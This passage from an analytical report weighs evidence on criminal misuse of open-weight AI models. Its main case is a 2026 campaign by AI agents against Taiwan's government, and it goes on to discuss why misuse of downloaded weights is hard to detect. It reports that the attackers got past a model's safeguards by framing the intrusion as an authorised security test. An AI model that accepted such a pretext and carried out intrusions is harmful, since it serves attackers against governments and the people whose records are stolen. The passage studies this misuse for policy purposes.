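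The case is evidence of what gpt-oss-20b can do in a laboratory, so it belongs with the worst-case tests. The initial report of harmful use identified no victim, which was a reason to doubt it even before the university came forward.

### The attack on Taiwan's government

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream reported that hackers had used a system of AI agents against Taiwan's government in July. Over four days, the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 user accounts and took about 2,500 personnel records, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). The agents also scanned a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses.

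Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed AI-assisted attacks from abroad and said the agencies had successfully "handled" them, as reported in AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). The attack is therefore well established, but the detailed figures come from Dream.

The role of open-weight models is much less clear. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* says that the hackers used open-source AI models, but the only products it names are Hermes and OpenClaw. Both are agent frameworks, which give a model tools and pass it tasks. Open frameworks can generally work with closed models, so the framework's name doesn't identify the model or its size. Nothing in the coverage suggests the model was small.

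There is reason to doubt that the hackers used a model with its safeguards removed. Dream found that they got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as an authorised security test, and they would have had little need for a cover story if the model had already lost its refusals. They may have used an unmodified open model or a closed one.

According to SecurityBrief Asia, Dream found up to eight agents working at the same time, which could all be copies of one model. Dream inferred from the language in the files that the operator used Chinese, but didn't link the attack to any government. Some coverage was less careful, such as TechRadar's claim that China launched the attack with eight open-source AI models. Accounts also differ on how much the system did by itself. The ministry described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents, and Dream stressed how much careful adjustment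 such a system needs.

The attack is a confirmed harmful use of AI. It would be evidence against releasing open weights if investigators found that the hackers used a downloadable model, and evidence against releasing Gemma-style models only if that model was small. To show that the hackers needed an open model, investigators would also have to show that a closed one wouldn't have worked, and criminals have already used Claude, a closed model, for serious attacks.

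### Why misuse of downloaded weights is hard to see

Anthropic reported in the autumn of 2025 that it had stopped a largely autonomous espionage campaign. It could describe the campaign because the attackers had used its service. When people download a model and run it themselves, its developer has no record of what they do with it.

Dream discovered the Taiwan operation by coming across an online archive of nearly 1,400 of the attackers' files, and a more careful group would have left less evidence.

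This difference distorts any comparison of known cases. Suppose criminals commit 100 crimes with closed models and 100 with downloaded ones, and investigators can identify the model in 30 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second. The public record will contain 30 crimes with closed models and two with downloaded ones, so closed models will appear to be used in 15 times as many crimes even though the true numbers are equal.

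A clean record for a particular open model is also weak evidence. If people have committed *N* crimes with it and each has a probability *d* of becoming public with the model named, the probability that none does is

$$(1 - d)^N$$

If each crime had a 2 per cent chance of leaving a public trace, there would be a 36 per cent chance that 50 crimes left none, but less than a 2 per cent chance that 200 did. The detection rate is invented, and nobody knows the real one. On these assumptions, finding no public trace would be good evidence that there had not been hundreds of crimes, but poor evidence that there had not been a few dozen.

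By the same reasoning, opponents of release cannot assume that hidden cases exist, because there would also be no known cases if nobody had committed crimes with the model. Investigators might never learn which model helped to cause an epidemic or a long power cut, but everyone would know that it had happened. The lack of known cases is therefore more reassuring about catastrophes than about fraud, harassment or abusive text, which victims may not report or may not recognise as the work of AI.

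### What better measurement would need

Police forces and security companies could make their incident reports much more useful with little effort by stating which model an offender used, its size, whether someone had altered it, and how they know. "Open-source AI" is too vague because it can refer to the model or to the software around it, as the Taiwan case illustrates. If investigators don't know which model it was, they should say so, so that nobody guesses.

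Computers that police seize may still hold the model's files. Investigators can calculate a digital fingerprint for each file and compare it with a list of fingerprints from published models. The list would have to be long, because every compressed copy has a different fingerprint and 10a Labs found more than 8,000 such copies. To trace files that match nothing on the list, investigators would need methods that researchers are still developing.

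Some people run models on servers that anyone can reach over the internet, often by mistake. Researchers could survey these servers and record which models they offer, which would reflect actual use better than download counts do. The survey would still miss every offline computer and wouldn't show what people asked the models. Hosting companies can see more, and Hadley wants those that run models for customers to make proportionate checks on anyone using a stripped model at scale.

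Better records of this kind would mostly improve the evidence of harmful use. Showing that an open model was necessary for a crime also requires evidence of what the offender would have done without it. Investigators could look for signs that a suspect had first tried a closed model and switched to a downloaded one after a refusal or an account ban. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could help by checking their logs when police give them a suspect's name. A pattern of such switches would be evidence that open weights had made crimes possible. If most suspects had got what they wanted from a closed model or an ordinary web search, the marginal risk of open models would look small.
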